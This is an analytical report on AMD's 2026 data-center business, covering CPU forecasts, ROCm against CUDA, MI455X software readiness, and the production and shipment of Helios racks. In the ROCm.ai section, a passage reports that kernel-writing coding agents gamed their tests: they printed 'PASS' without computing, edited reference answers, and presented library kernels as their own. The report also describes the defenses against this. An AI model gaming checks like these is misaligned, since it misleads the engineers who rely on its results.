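The last two forecasts imply a market of $27 billion to $29 billion in 2025, and the $60 billion figure applies 18% growth to that base. So AMD nearly doubled its estimate for 2030 in 11 weeks. Real orders may have justified the increase, but a forecast that changes so quickly is a weak basis for planning four years ahead.

AMD also raised its forecast for accelerators. In 2025, it expected a $500 billion market in 2028, and by July 2026 it expected $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to Fierce Network, which cautions that these are a vendor's forecasts. Futuriom's *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference* (2026) reports that AMD puts the total AI computing market at $2 trillion in 2030 and rounds the CPU part to $200 billion.

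Even if AMD's forecast is right, customers will spend more than six times as much on accelerators as on server CPUs in 2030. They could still buy one CPU per GPU, because CPUs cost much less. GPU spending could also grow faster than CPU spending under the same forecast, although AMD's server sales would still benefit.

### Objections and replies

AMD profits if customers believe they need more CPUs, and so do most of the people who agree with AMD. For example, Ian Finder of Nvidia calls agent work fundamentally CPU-bound in Redpanda's *Hello, Agent*, a podcast about Nvidia's Vera CPU. Meta is a more useful source because it is a large buyer, though it has a financial interest in AMD through its share warrants. Its head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, said at AMD's conference that CPUs "have become at least as important, if not more", Fierce Network reports.

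Software could reduce the need for new hardware. Raj and colleagues had the CPU and GPU work on different parts of a batch at the same time, which raised throughput by up to 1.7 times. In the best case, SwarmX doubled the throughput of its production cluster. Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries in one search service accounted for 67% of its searches. Storing the results removed 35% of the redundant searches.

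Better scheduling keeps GPUs busier too, so it can reduce the need for both CPUs and GPUs without changing their ratio. It also makes agents cheaper to run, which may lead people to use them more. AMD's forecast depends on that extra use outweighing the savings, which none of these experiments tested.

More demand for CPUs also doesn't guarantee more sales for AMD. Nvidia sells Vera for the same work, and Amazon designs its own Arm-based Graviton processors. Arm, which licenses the designs behind many such chips, now has its own processor, the AGI CPU. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports that Arm claims a 20% lead per chip and nearly twice the performance per rack over AMD's Epyc 9755 on seven agent workloads. The rack figure comes from Arm's own model, and the 9755 is older than Venice. But Arm developed the test method with Meta and OpenAI,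 two of AMD's largest customers, so both are at least considering how Arm processors would handle their agents.

Papermaster's reply is that businesses have decades of x86 software and won't move it, though that gives AMD little protection in new cloud sandboxes.

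## ROCm against CUDA: the state of AMD's software

Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, in 2007. AMD followed with the first version of ROCm in April 2016, according to AMD's *ROCm 10.0*. Most AI developers still write for Nvidia's chips first. Weak software has already lost AMD sales. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X but skipped the next two generations, which Shan and colleagues attribute to unreliable memory and poor software. Microsoft has since agreed to deploy Helios.

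### What holds users to CUDA

A company that moves a model from Nvidia's chips to AMD's has to replace several layers of software, or at least test them again:

| Layer | Its job | On Nvidia's chips | On AMD's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and compiler | Turn source code into GPU instructions | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton |
| Tuned kernels | Multiply matrices, compute attention | cuBLAS, cuDNN | hipBLASLt, AITER |
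| Communication | Move data between GPUs and servers | NCCL, NVSHMEM, NIXL | RCCL, rocSHMEM, MoRI |
| Frameworks | Train and serve whole models | PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang | PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang |
| Cluster software | Route requests among many servers | Dynamo | ATOMesh |

The compiler is the easiest layer to replace. HIP's functions copy CUDA's almost name for name, so a conversion tool can translate much of a program. AMD keeps adding matching functions, and its *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) list three for managing kernels that were added in November 2026. PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models, keeps the prefix "torch.cuda" on AMD's chips, so existing scripts need few changes.

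Tuned kernels tie software more closely to Nvidia. A translated kernel may give correct results but run slowly, because its block sizes and memory layouts were chosen for an Nvidia chip. AMD therefore maintains AITER, a library of AI kernels tuned for its own GPUs, some written in assembly language. Triton, an open language from OpenAI, reduces the work. The programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers, and the compiler assigns them to threads. The same source code can therefore run on both companies' chips, although the fastest settings still differ from chip to chip.

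AMD's communication software partly depends on Nvidia. AMD builds RCCL, the library GPUs use to combine their results, from the source code of Nvidia's NCCL, so it has to catch up each time Nvidia changes NCCL. When Shan and colleagues asked in 2025 whether Nvidia would help AMD adapt to a major rewrite of NCCL, Nvidia refused. AMD developed MoRI, another communication library, itself. Half of MoRI sends tokens to experts on other GPUs, and the other half moves key-value caches between servers.

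Most companies that serve open models use vLLM or SGLang and never write a kernel. This helps AMD if both programs work on its chips when a new model comes out, which depends largely on testing. Before vLLM's maintainers accept a change, automated tests run on real GPUs, and a failed gating test blocks the change. If a test gates only on Nvidia's chips, a developer can break vLLM for AMD's users without noticing, and AMD's engineers have to find and fix the bug later.

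Habit adds to all this. Engineers know Nvidia's tools, and most published examples use them.

### What "open" covers

AMD publishes the source code of ROCm's compiler, runtime and libraries, as StorageReview notes. Chips and Cheese used it to study the MI455X's instruction set before the launch. A customer who finds a bug can fix it without waiting for AMD, and a coding agent can trace an error from vLLM to the library that caused it. Nvidia publishes some of its software, including NCCL, but keeps important parts such as cuBLAS closed.

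The platform is only partly open, even though it has open source code. AMD supplies firmware as finished images, which server makers pass on to customers. Outside developers can read the code for an MI455X but may not have one to run it on.

Nvidia's open-source code has also helped AMD. NIXL is Nvidia's library for moving key-value caches between servers, and AMD used to maintain a separate copy. In 2026 Nvidia agreed to accept AMD's changes and merged the first of them in June. Shan and colleagues, who had encouraged both sides, report that a follow-up version moved data between two MI355X servers at 341 gigabits a second. At that speed, moving the 290-megabyte cache of an 8,192-token prompt would take about 7 milliseconds.

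### Faster support for new models on the MI355X

SemiAnalysis has the best outside evidence on AMD's software, but it isn't a detached observer. It advises AMD's managers, contributes fixes to vLLM, and gains influence when companies tune their chips for its InferenceX benchmark.

SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* compared two versions of vLLM running Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model, on the MI355X in March 2026. Throughput rose 7.7-fold in 25 days, and interactivity rose up to 15-fold. Shan and colleagues later put the gain in interactivity at up to 18-fold. The chip was the same, so the gains came from software. The fixes went into vLLM itself, where every user could get them.

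After the fixes, the MI355X peaked at 2,687 tokens a second per GPU, 67% of the 4,021 that Nvidia's B200 reached on a single server. At those speeds, the MI355X produces cheaper tokens only if it costs less than two-thirds as much per hour as the B200. SemiAnalysis says this is true for some customers at some settings.

AMD has since done better with MiniMax M3, another large open model. Shan and colleagues report that the MI355X caught up with the B200 on it, and that AMD's engineers quickly built a competitive disaggregated version, with prefill and decode on separate GPUs. The engineers had struggled for months to do the same with DeepSeek-R1.

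The MiniMax result used ATOM, AMD's own serving engine. Wccftech describes ATOM's vLLM plugin as a place to test improvements before they move into vLLM, so a customer who runs plain vLLM may have to wait for the same speed. Shan and colleagues note that ATOM lacks features that a commercial service needs, such as moving idle caches to CPU memory.

AMD claims, based on its own tests, that ROCm 10 overall delivers 3.3 times the inference performance of ROCm 7, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD ROCm 10 Brings 3.3x Higher Inference Performance*. The larger gain on Kimi K2.5 makes that number believable for some models, but such ratios depend heavily on how poorly the older version ran them.

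### Wide expert parallelism: 32 experts per GPU or four

In March, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack was still 4.7 to 5.3 times as fast per GPU as the MI355X on Kimi K2.5. Better kernels on each chip explain only part of the gap. Nvidia's rack also split prefill from decode and spread the model's experts over many GPUs, while most of the MI355X tests used a single server with four or eight GPUs.

DeepSeek-R1 shows why the spreading helps. Most of its layers have 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. On 64, each holds only four, an arrangement that engineers call wide expert parallelism. Suppose every GPU is generating answers for 64 users, with the weights in FP4:

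| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per GPU in each layer | 32 | 4 |
| Memory for expert weights per GPU | 41 GB | 5 GB |
| Users in total | 512 | 4,096 |
| Average tokens per expert in each step | 16 | 128 |
| Expert calculations per GPU (experts × tokens) | 512 | 512 |

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, but with 64 GPUs, each one reads only an eighth as many expert weights. Each also has 36 more gigabytes of memory free, enough for the caches of about 120 more prompts of 8,192 tokens.

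In Nvidia's own tests of the related DeepSeek-V3.2 on a GB200 rack, wide expert parallelism across 16 or 32 GPUs raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times compared with using four or eight.

Spreading the experts across GPUs adds communication between them. 64 MI355X GPUs take up eight servers, so much of the traffic has to travel between servers, while in Helios it could stay inside the rack. A full rack of 72 GPUs with four experts each would have room for all 256 experts plus second copies of the 32 busiest.

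Software can hide some of the delay by dividing the users into two batches. While one batch's tokens travel between GPUs, the GPUs process the other batch. SGLang's developers claim that this technique can up to double throughput, and it was on their roadmap for the first half of 2025. MoRI's support for it reached SGLang only on 20 February 2026. Within days, a maintainer reported that the change had broken the project's tests and asked AMD to withdraw it and fix it.

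### Optimizations that fail in combination

By Shan and colleagues' account, open software for Nvidia's chips has offered disaggregation with wide expert parallelism since early 2024. AMD's first public recipe appeared in January 2026. By July, the pieces worked together for some models and settings on the MI355X and failed for others:

| Model and arrangement | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, disaggregated, experts over 8 GPUs | In SGLang's nightly tests |
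| DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi, experts over 16 GPUs | Ran on four servers, but the automated tests still awaited review |
| Kimi with 4-bit integer weights, experts over 16 GPUs | Decode ran only without graph capture |
| Kimi, attention and experts over 8 GPUs | Left out after a GPU memory fault |
| DeepSeek-R1, experts over several GPUs, 64 requests at once | Ran, but with less accurate answers |

(Graph capture records a long series of kernel launches and replays it with one command, so turning it off usually costs speed.)

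Even when AMD's disaggregated setups worked, Shan and colleagues found that they were often slower than a single server or only slightly faster. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, with two to three times the throughput at the same speed per user.

Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, when AMD's software combined disaggregation with data-parallel attention, in which each GPU computes attention for its own share of the users. Without data-parallel attention, the model scored above 95%. InferenceX found the fault through its accuracy checks, and AMD fixed it.

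Another fault appeared only when few requests ran at once. An AITER kernel for FP4 experts adds up partial results in a block of memory that had not been set to zero, so numbers left over from earlier work could end up in the total. The model still wrote fluent text, but all of it was wrong and it scored zero on GSM8K, a failure that a speed test alone would not have caught.

AMD patched the kernel in June, but part of the problem remained. With exactly 64 requests in progress, the score was about 80%, compared with 94% at every other level tested, which means more than three times as many wrong answers. AMD blamed rare numerical cases in the kernels that convert data to low precision, and declined to prioritize a fix. The number of requests in a real service varies throughout the day, so answers could get worse whenever that number reached 64, and the operator would be unlikely to notice.

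### Too few tests and too few GPUs

Tests of individual kernels miss many of these faults. If AMD supported ten models in three number formats, with four ways of dividing each model among GPUs, and with or without disaggregation, it would have 240 combinations to test on every generation of chips.

AMD made progress on software testing in 2026. In June, it added gating tests on its own chips for eight groups of vLLM functions, and SGLang began nightly tests of disaggregated inference on two MI355X servers. But AMD missed its goal of matching at least 90% of Nvidia's gating tests in vLLM by the July conference. Shan and colleagues say that managers had moved GPU clusters from the vLLM team to other uses. They also found no nightly tests of AMD's Pollara network card in llm-d, though Nvidia's equivalent card had them. The llm-d software serves models on Kubernetes, which many companies use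 to run their clusters.

The underlying problem is that AMD's own engineers have too few GPUs. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips in July and planned to add 6,000 MI325X and MI355X chips later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that it would still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable development capacity. They rely partly on complaints from AMD's engineers, which outsiders can't check, but anyone can see the missing tests in the public code.

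Coding agents make the shortage worse because each agent needs GPUs to test its code. The smallest disaggregated test uses two servers, or 16 GPUs. All 8,000 additional chips could run 500 such tests at once, enough for only 25 engineers with 20 agents each.

### The MI455X in July 2026

AMD said at the launch that PyTorch, Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled on MI455X and seeing great results". Shan and colleagues went through the public code that month and found much less:

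| Software | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Build support, inactive in released versions | Tests on the chip, several fast matrix and attention kernels |
| AITER and FlyDSL (kernels) | Well over 100 proposed changes, about a quarter of them closed without merging | A finished kernel for wide expert parallelism |
| SGLang | A nightly software image | Tests on the chip, wide expert parallelism |
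| vLLM | Four models on a simulator and early chips, with unstable results | MoRI, which AMD had removed from the build |
| ATOM | Cache transfer over the scale-up network | Wide expert parallelism, full tests on the MI455X |

Much of the gap comes from the new instruction set and its 32-thread waves, which require AMD to rewrite and retune many kernels. Public test machines were also missing. SGLang's image for the MI455X was built on a generic server, and no MI455X was available to check whether it ran. AMD had planned to have nightly vLLM and SGLang tests on the new chip by the July conference. It then postponed them to October but was trying to start sooner.

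Both accounts can be true. A framework is "enabled" in a narrow sense once it runs one model on one tray, and AMD must have had working software in its laboratory to measure DeepSeek V4 Flash on the MI455X. AMD may also have had unpublished code. But the public recipes for DeepSeek ran on a single node without disaggregation or wide expert parallelism, which are largely why a customer buys a 72-GPU rack.

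### What had changed by December

AMD released three versions of ROCm between the launch and the end of November but did not announce support for the MI455X in any of them. The *ROCm Core SDK 10.0.0 release notes* list two Radeon gaming cards as the newly supported GPUs. In October, AMD added one Radeon workstation card, according to the *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026). Version 10.2, released on 18 November, added support only for Ryzen processors with built-in graphics.

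Four months after AMD described vLLM and SGLang as already enabled, its standard release, version 10.2, did not officially support either framework on the MI455X. The release notes limit each framework to a list of named chips, and neither list includes the MI455X under its code name, gfx1250. The driver and firmware table and the GPU partitioning table cover nothing newer than the MI350 series, although AMD advertises partitioning for the MI455X.

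The same release does contain a lot of work on the MI455X:

- hipBLASLt, the matrix library, gained more 8-, 16- and 32-bit multiplications for the chip.
- The backward pass of attention, a step in training, became faster through use of the chip's Tensor Data Mover.
- Programmers can sample the chip's performance counters for as long as a program runs.
- AMD's monitoring tool can report lost and restored links in the scale-up network.

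The last item in particular is useful only to someone with a rack. The most likely explanation is that AMD gives early software and engineering help directly to the few large companies receiving Helios, and will announce general support later. That order would be reasonable, but it would leave smaller cloud companies worse off because they depend on the public versions. AMD says that chips missing from its support list may still work with nightly builds, but a company with paying customers would want more assurance.

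Communication between GPUs has also improved. AMD describes its work on the RCCL and rocSHMEM communication libraries as the largest investment in ROCm 10.0, and says it aimed to close the gaps with Nvidia's libraries. Among other changes, a GPU can now start a network transfer without going through the CPU, and jobs that span hundreds of GPUs start faster. These are the right gaps to work on for Helios, but AMD published no measurements of the changes on a full rack.

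### ROCm.ai and the agents that write kernels

AMD introduced ROCm.ai at the July conference and began releasing it with ROCm 10.0. Its three parts include a command-line tool that installs software, starts models and diagnoses faults, and AMD Skills, which are packages of instructions that teach coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor how to use AMD's platform. In ITPro's *AMD expands its software stack with Rocm.ai*, Vamsi Boppana, AMD's head of AI, described the idea as reaching developers "through the AI coding agents they already use".

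Hyperloom, the third part, tries to make a running model faster without an engineer directing each step. Its kernel-writing component is GEAK, short for "Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels". A candidate kernel goes through these stages:

1. Hyperloom runs the model in vLLM or SGLang and records how long each operation takes.
2. An analysis agent finds the kernels that hold up the rest.
3. GEAK's agents write new versions of a slow kernel in Triton, HIP or another kernel language.
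4. A testing tool runs each candidate, compares its output with a trusted version and measures its speed.
5. Hyperloom runs the whole model with the old kernel and again with the new one. It counts the candidate as an improvement only if the complete service passes this comparison.
6. The cycle starts again with the next bottleneck.

Testing the whole model matters because a faster kernel may hardly speed up the service. If a kernel takes 10% of the running time and an agent doubles its speed, total throughput rises by only about 5%. The new version may also use memory in a way that slows down the kernels around it.

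AMD says Hyperloom reduces weeks of tuning to hours. Shan and colleagues found in GEAK's records that rewriting a matrix operation that limited decode raised end-to-end speed on the MI355X by 21.8%, which required cutting total running time by about 18%. GEAK did much less well on the grouped matrix multiplications that process experts, which wide expert parallelism needs. Gains there stopped at around 10%.

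An agent that gets credit for passing tests may look for the easiest way to pass them. It can print "PASS" without doing the calculation, or edit the reference answer to match its own wrong one. It can also call a fast kernel from AMD's existing libraries and present the result as its own. AMD's developers had to guard against all three. GEAK can discard an agent's edits to the test files. Apex, a related tool, turns agents' work into training data, so undetected cheating could teach future agents to cheat. It looks for hard-coded "PASS" messages and bans calls to certain libraries.

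The test software can also give misleading results. For a time, GEAK measured the original kernel instead of the agent's version, so its scores were meaningless. Even a sound test can miss an error in a kernel that wasn't written to cheat it. The AITER fault appeared only at certain numbers of requests, so the kernel would have passed a test that used other batch sizes.

Hyperloom looks up a competitor's speed result on InferenceX and tries to beat it, which gives its agents a clear goal. But InferenceX's standard tests use short, unrelated requests, so a kernel that the agents tune for those tests may speed up long coding sessions less.

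As of ROCm 10.0, AMD listed Hyperloom as running on the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X. The public version therefore couldn't yet help with the MI455X, the chip with the most kernels left to write.

### Claude at Anthropic and Triton at OpenAI

According to Shan and colleagues, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said he used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. He gave Claude the objective with a "/goal" command, which lets it keep working toward a result.

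If a large AI company can move its software to another chip in a weekend, habit and unfamiliar tools are no longer much of a barrier. But getting software to run is only the first stage, and the account includes no figures for speed, accuracy or the number of GPUs. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared, because it already ran Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A company whose code has only run on CUDA would probably have more work to do.

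In the launch release, AMD announced a multiyear collaboration to continue this work. Engineers from both companies will use Claude to tune workloads for Instinct GPUs and speed up ROCm's development. AMD will also adopt Claude across its engineering teams.

OpenAI relies more on Triton, a portable language, and is using it with AMD to optimize "GPT-class workloads" for the MI455X and Helios. Triton suits a new chip because its compiler, not each kernel's author, assigns work to threads. Once AMD adds support for 32-thread waves to the compiler, many existing kernels should need only new settings. The most demanding kernels may still need manual work. AMD, for example, wrote its NVFP4 matrix kernel for the MI455X in assembly. Neither OpenAI nor AMD has published results from their joint work.

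These collaborations also make the gaps in public software less important for AMD's early Helios sales. Unlike smaller companies that download vLLM, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own serving software and engineers who can fix AMD's code.

### Are coding agents enough to close the gap?

SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI accelerators. By July 2026 it gave AMD "a great chance of success", provided the company solved the production problems with Helios and gave its engineers enough stable GPU clusters.

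Coding agents are a large part of the reason. Nvidia's advantage used to include thousands of engineers who knew how to make AI software fast, and agents can now do some of that work. Shan and colleagues describe how a team of two and a half engineers at SemiAnalysis used agents to fix faults in vLLM and in Nvidia's own serving software, often within a day of a model's release. They say this would have been impossible three to six months earlier. AMD may gain more from agents than Nvidia does, because it has more missing code to write and more of its code is open for agents to read.

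Nvidia can use the same agents, though, and its lead has shifted to systems of many GPUs. A fault in such a system can depend on a combination of the model, the number format, the network and the number of users. An agent can propose a fix in minutes, but it needs the right hardware to test it. For Helios, that eventually means a full rack, and each rack AMD kept for testing in 2026 was one fewer it could ship. Nvidia also has less to redo this year, because its instruction set changed far less than AMD's.

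The evidence supports both views, but for different parts of the software. On single servers, where agents can test their work cheaply, AMD has closed much of the gap in months. Across many servers, it has improved more slowly and less reliably. *AMD's Helios gains ground in challenge to Nvidia's CUDA* (Liang, 2026) also names stable operation in large clusters as one of AMD's two remaining hurdles. More agents won't remove that hurdle unless AMD also gives them racks to test on. Gating tests for the MI455X in vLLM and SGLang, including tests of wide expert parallelism, would be a good sign because AMD would then have to keep those combinations working after every change.

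## From "full production" to working racks

It can take months to put a finished MI455X into use. Manufacturers have to build it into a tray, join 24 trays into a rack and test them together. The customer then has to install the rack and check that it works. Lisa Su said in July 2026 that Helios was "in full production", which could refer to several of these stages.

### The stages from chip to service

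| Stage | What happens | Helios on 23 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Engineers test early chips and racks and correct the design | OpenAI had tested a pre-production rack for months |
| Chip production | TSMC makes the dies and packages them with memory | Under way |
| Tray assembly | Workers fit GPUs, processors, cables and cooling pipes into each tray | Under way, by AMD's account |
| Rack assembly and testing | Technicians slide the trays in, tune the links and run the rack under load | Under way, but slow according to Shan and colleagues |
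| Shipping and installation | The customer connects power, coolant and the network between racks | Due to start in late September |
| Acceptance | The customer runs its own tests before taking over the rack | Still to come |
| Regular service | The rack trains models or answers users' requests every day | Still to come |

The stages overlap, since a factory can assemble trays from one batch of chips while TSMC makes the next. An advanced chip takes several months to go from blank wafer to finished package, so AMD almost certainly ordered the chips for September's racks by the spring.

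"Full production" has no standard definition, and Su gave no production rate. AMD's launch release has the plainer phrase "now in production". In August, Su told investors that Helios was in production and that initial shipments would begin later in the quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*. The best reading of these statements is that factories had started building the final design for sale. "Full" also suggests a high rate of production, which is doubtful because in November Su still expected growth to accelerate "as we scale Helios and Venice production", as quoted by Blackwood (2026) in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*.

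Nvidia had used "full production" more loosely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production, but Nvidia promised products from its partners only for the second half of the year. The rack CoreWeave tested in July was still a pre-production model. AMD's first volume shipments came about two months after Su's statement, so her claim was fairly modest by industry standards.

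### The dispute over a delay

SemiAnalysis forecast in February 2026 that AMD would make only engineering samples and low volumes of Helios that year. It blamed manufacturing delays and expected mass production and the first tokens from production racks in the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied the delay and said Helios was on schedule for the second half of 2026.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because AMD was defending a start date while SemiAnalysis was mostly forecasting volume. If AMD had shipped ten racks in September and few more before the new year, both could have claimed to be right.

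Su made her "full production" statement on 23 July. Two days later, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that Helios was in a slow production ramp (the rise in factory output from the first units to the planned rate). They also expected the Vera Rubin rack to deliver tokens at scale before Helios did.

This is again compatible with what Su said. A factory would be in production but ramping slowly if it completed a few racks a week and had to repair half of them before they passed their tests.

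Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's supply-chain sources, but the firm correctly listed Anthropic as a future AMD customer about three months before AMD announced the deal. SemiAnalysis also sells its forecasts to investors, so it gains from having a view that differs from AMD's, while AMD had customers and shareholders to reassure.

### Cables inside the trays

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the difficulty to flyover cables. Most electronics carry signals between chips through copper traces in the circuit board. At very high speeds, the board material absorbs a lot of the signal, so designers can instead run a thin shielded cable over the board from a point near the chip to the connector, which preserves the signal better. But workers have to route and plug in each cable, the cables obstruct cooling, and technicians may have to move them to replace a part.

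Helios has these cables in both kinds of tray:

- **Compute trays:** up to 12 cables from the supplier Molex connect the GPUs to their network cards, one for each card. They share a space 48 millimeters high with cooling tubes and power cables. A rack with three network cards per GPU has 216 of them.
- **Switch trays:** 1,728 cables run from the connectors at the back to the two switch chips. This equals the number of wire pairs that one switch tray needs (864 lanes, with a pair for each direction), so the six trays together carry all 10,368 pairs of the scale-up network.

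Shan and colleagues estimate that the flyover cables cost $24,576 per rack, which is very little for a machine worth millions. The bigger drawback is the time that assembly and repair take, because every cable is a possible point of failure.

With so many connections, even a low defect rate would leave most racks with at least one fault. If each of the 10,368 pairs has a 99.99% chance of working when the rack is first assembled, and faults are independent, only about 35% of racks would have no faulty pair. For about 90% to pass the first time, a manufacturer would need to raise that chance to 99.999%, or one faulty pair in 100,000.

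Testing each switch tray before it goes into the rack helps. At the 99.99% rate, 84% of trays would pass, and workers could repair the others on a bench. But some faults appear only in the complete rack. Link errors there may come from a cable in the switch tray, a connector, the backplane, a badly tuned retimer or one of the chips, so technicians have to swap parts until the errors stop.

Helios is designed to keep running if a link fails in service. But a customer is unlikely to accept a new rack with a failed link, especially if the fault could be the first sign of a bad connector.

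Shan and colleagues also report reliability problems with the backplane. They give no failure rate, so it is hard to judge whether these problems set AMD back by days or months.

### Why AMD kept the cables

AMD modeled much of Helios on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, which also have flyover cables. Nvidia found the cabled design so hard to assemble that it designed a cableless tray for Vera Rubin, in which the boards plug directly into one another. Nvidia says the new tray is up to 18 times faster to assemble and service. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia announced the change too late for AMD to adopt it for Helios.

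The change might have been difficult even with more time. Signals lose more strength in a circuit board than in a flyover cable, and AMD already needs retimers for many of its scale-up links. Without the cables, it would probably have needed better signaling circuits, more expensive boards or even more retimers.

Nvidia's history also gives AMD some reason for optimism, because the GB200 and GB300 racks used the same kind of cables and still sold in very large numbers. The cables make a production ramp slower and more laborious, but factories can learn to build them reliably.

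### What AMD had shipped by November

AMD's third quarter ended on 26 September, according to ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое* (2026). If AMD kept to its July schedule, it made its first shipments in the last weeks of the quarter.

On the 3 November results call, Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter. Kovar reports that she named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as customers that "brought their first Helios racks online quickly". *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the deliveries as the first revenue shipments of Helios systems, so AMD had sold this hardware, not just lent it for testing.

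"In volume" referred to the GPUs. AMD could ship thousands of them to the companies that build the racks weeks or more before those racks pass their tests. Su gave no number for GPU shipments or working racks.

AMD's third-quarter revenue beat its forecast, but the total doesn't show how much came from Helios. AMD reported $13.377 billion, $77 million above the top of the range it had forecast in August (about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million). Data-center revenue rose 27% from the second quarter, and according to Blackwood, AMD credits both its Epyc processors and the launch of the new GPUs. Strong CPU sales could account for a large part of the increase.

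The fourth-quarter forecast is more informative. AMD expects revenue of about $17 billion, 27% more than in the third quarter. 박 reports that the forecast has a range of plus or minus 3% and that analysts had expected $16.2 billion. AMD also expects its adjusted gross margin to slip from 56% to about 55%, which would be consistent with a new, expensive rack making up a larger share of sales.

The forecast implies $3.6 billion more revenue than in the third quarter. If all of that came from Helios racks, at an assumed $7 million each, it would amount to roughly 520 racks. The number would be lower if CPU sales also grew, and higher if AMD receives only part of a rack's price, as it probably does when another company builds the rack.

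That is a lot of racks for a first full quarter but few compared with the plans for 2027. On the call, an analyst put AMD's planned deployments for that year at roughly 3 gigawatts. Su replied that AMD was planning sites and power with its customers and knew which data centers the GPUs would go to. If all 3 gigawatts were for Helios, and each rack needed 275 kilowatts including cooling, AMD's customers would install about 10,900 racks in the year, or 2,700 a quarter. The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 is about a fifth of that rate.

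Part shortages could also limit the increase in output. Su visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and, according to Wheatley, said AMD had secured wafers, packaging, memory and other parts for much higher output. Having more parts won't increase rack output if assembly remains the slowest step.

### Deliveries by server makers

Kovar reports that Su forecast a large increase in Helios installations once server makers such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro started shipping their own versions in the fourth quarter. The five lead customers therefore had racks running before those companies started deliveries.

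In early December it was unclear whether those deliveries had begun. EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*, published on 2 December, still describes HPE as "slated to ship" Helios, with a global launch scheduled for 2026. The article is short and gives no shipping date, so it is weak evidence of a delay. But if HPE had not yet shipped, it had four weeks left to meet the 2026 schedule.

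### Racks in test and racks in service

A customer's first rack may be "online" without doing any regular work. The customer's engineers still have to install their own software, compare a model's answers with those from other chips, and see how the rack behaves when parts fail. Some software faults on the MI355X appeared only at particular numbers of requests, which is a good reason to take time over these checks.

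Su said customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios" and that AMD was seeing very strong performance. Both statements fit a rack that serves the public, and both fit one that runs realistic tests. What is known about individual customers points mostly to testing:

- **Meta** had begun testing and validating workloads on Helios racks by July, according to AMD. In November 박, citing Reuters, reported that it was testing early systems.
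- **Anthropic** is due to begin buying AMD's chips under its agreement in the first half of 2027, according to The Straits Times. A rack that was online by November 2026 was probably there to prepare the software.
- **OpenAI** expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter of 2026. Sachin Katti, who runs its compute strategy, spoke in July of deployment "at massive scale" from towards the end of the year. OpenAI may therefore be the first to move from tests to regular service.
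- **Microsoft** plans to run frontier models on Helios in its Azure cloud. Neither it nor **Oracle** is known to have opened the racks to ordinary cloud customers by early December.

According to Wheatley, Meta said in late October that its first "Helion" racks were running. The name is probably a mistake for Helios, since Helion is the CPU rack that AMD had introduced only that month. Even if they are Helios racks, they may not be the standard version, because most of Meta's orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies.

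### How Vera Rubin's schedule compares

Production of Nvidia's Vera Rubin was also delayed, but for a different reason. Memory suppliers had trouble reaching Nvidia's original speed target, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD set a lower speed target for its memory and avoided that delay. The company had more trouble with the rack, which it was building for the first time.

In July 2026 customers had pre-production versions of both Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, but there was more public evidence for Nvidia's system. CoreWeave had published measurements from its Vera Rubin rack, and MLPerf benchmark results for the system appeared on 16 September. In November the best public evidence for Helios was still Su's description.

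Nvidia also had more experience, because Vera Rubin was its third generation of 72-GPU racks, and Vera Rubin's trays were simpler than those in Helios. SemiAnalysis's expectation that Vera Rubin would reach large scale first is therefore plausible, but no public count of working racks for either system confirms it.

### The forecasts against the record

By early December 2026, AMD had been right about when Helios would start, while the dispute over volume remained open:

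| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, February: only low volume in 2026 | AMD reported volume GPU shipments but no number of racks | Open |
| SemiAnalysis, February: first production tokens in the second quarter of 2027 | Five customers were running models by 3 November 2026, perhaps only in tests | Probably too late |
| AMD, February: on schedule for the second half of 2026 | AMD shipped in the third quarter | Correct |
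| AMD, July: shipments from the end of the third quarter | AMD reported them for that quarter | Correct |
| Shan and colleagues, July: a slow ramp | Su expected the large increase in the fourth quarter | Plausible |
| Shan and colleagues, July: Vera Rubin first at scale | Nvidia's rack had more public test results | Likely |
| AMD, July: OpenAI online from the fourth quarter | OpenAI's first rack was online by 3 November | Correct |
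| AMD, November: about $17 billion in fourth-quarter revenue | AMD will report early in 2027 | Open |

AMD's correct forecasts were the easier ones to meet. One rack at OpenAI was enough to meet its OpenAI forecast, and a modest number of shipments before 26 September met two others. The revenue forecast is harder to meet because AMD can't reach $17 billion with a handful of racks, unless other products grow much faster than expected. SemiAnalysis's low-volume forecast is harder to score because "low" could mean dozens of racks or several hundred.

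### Helios 500 and Helios 600

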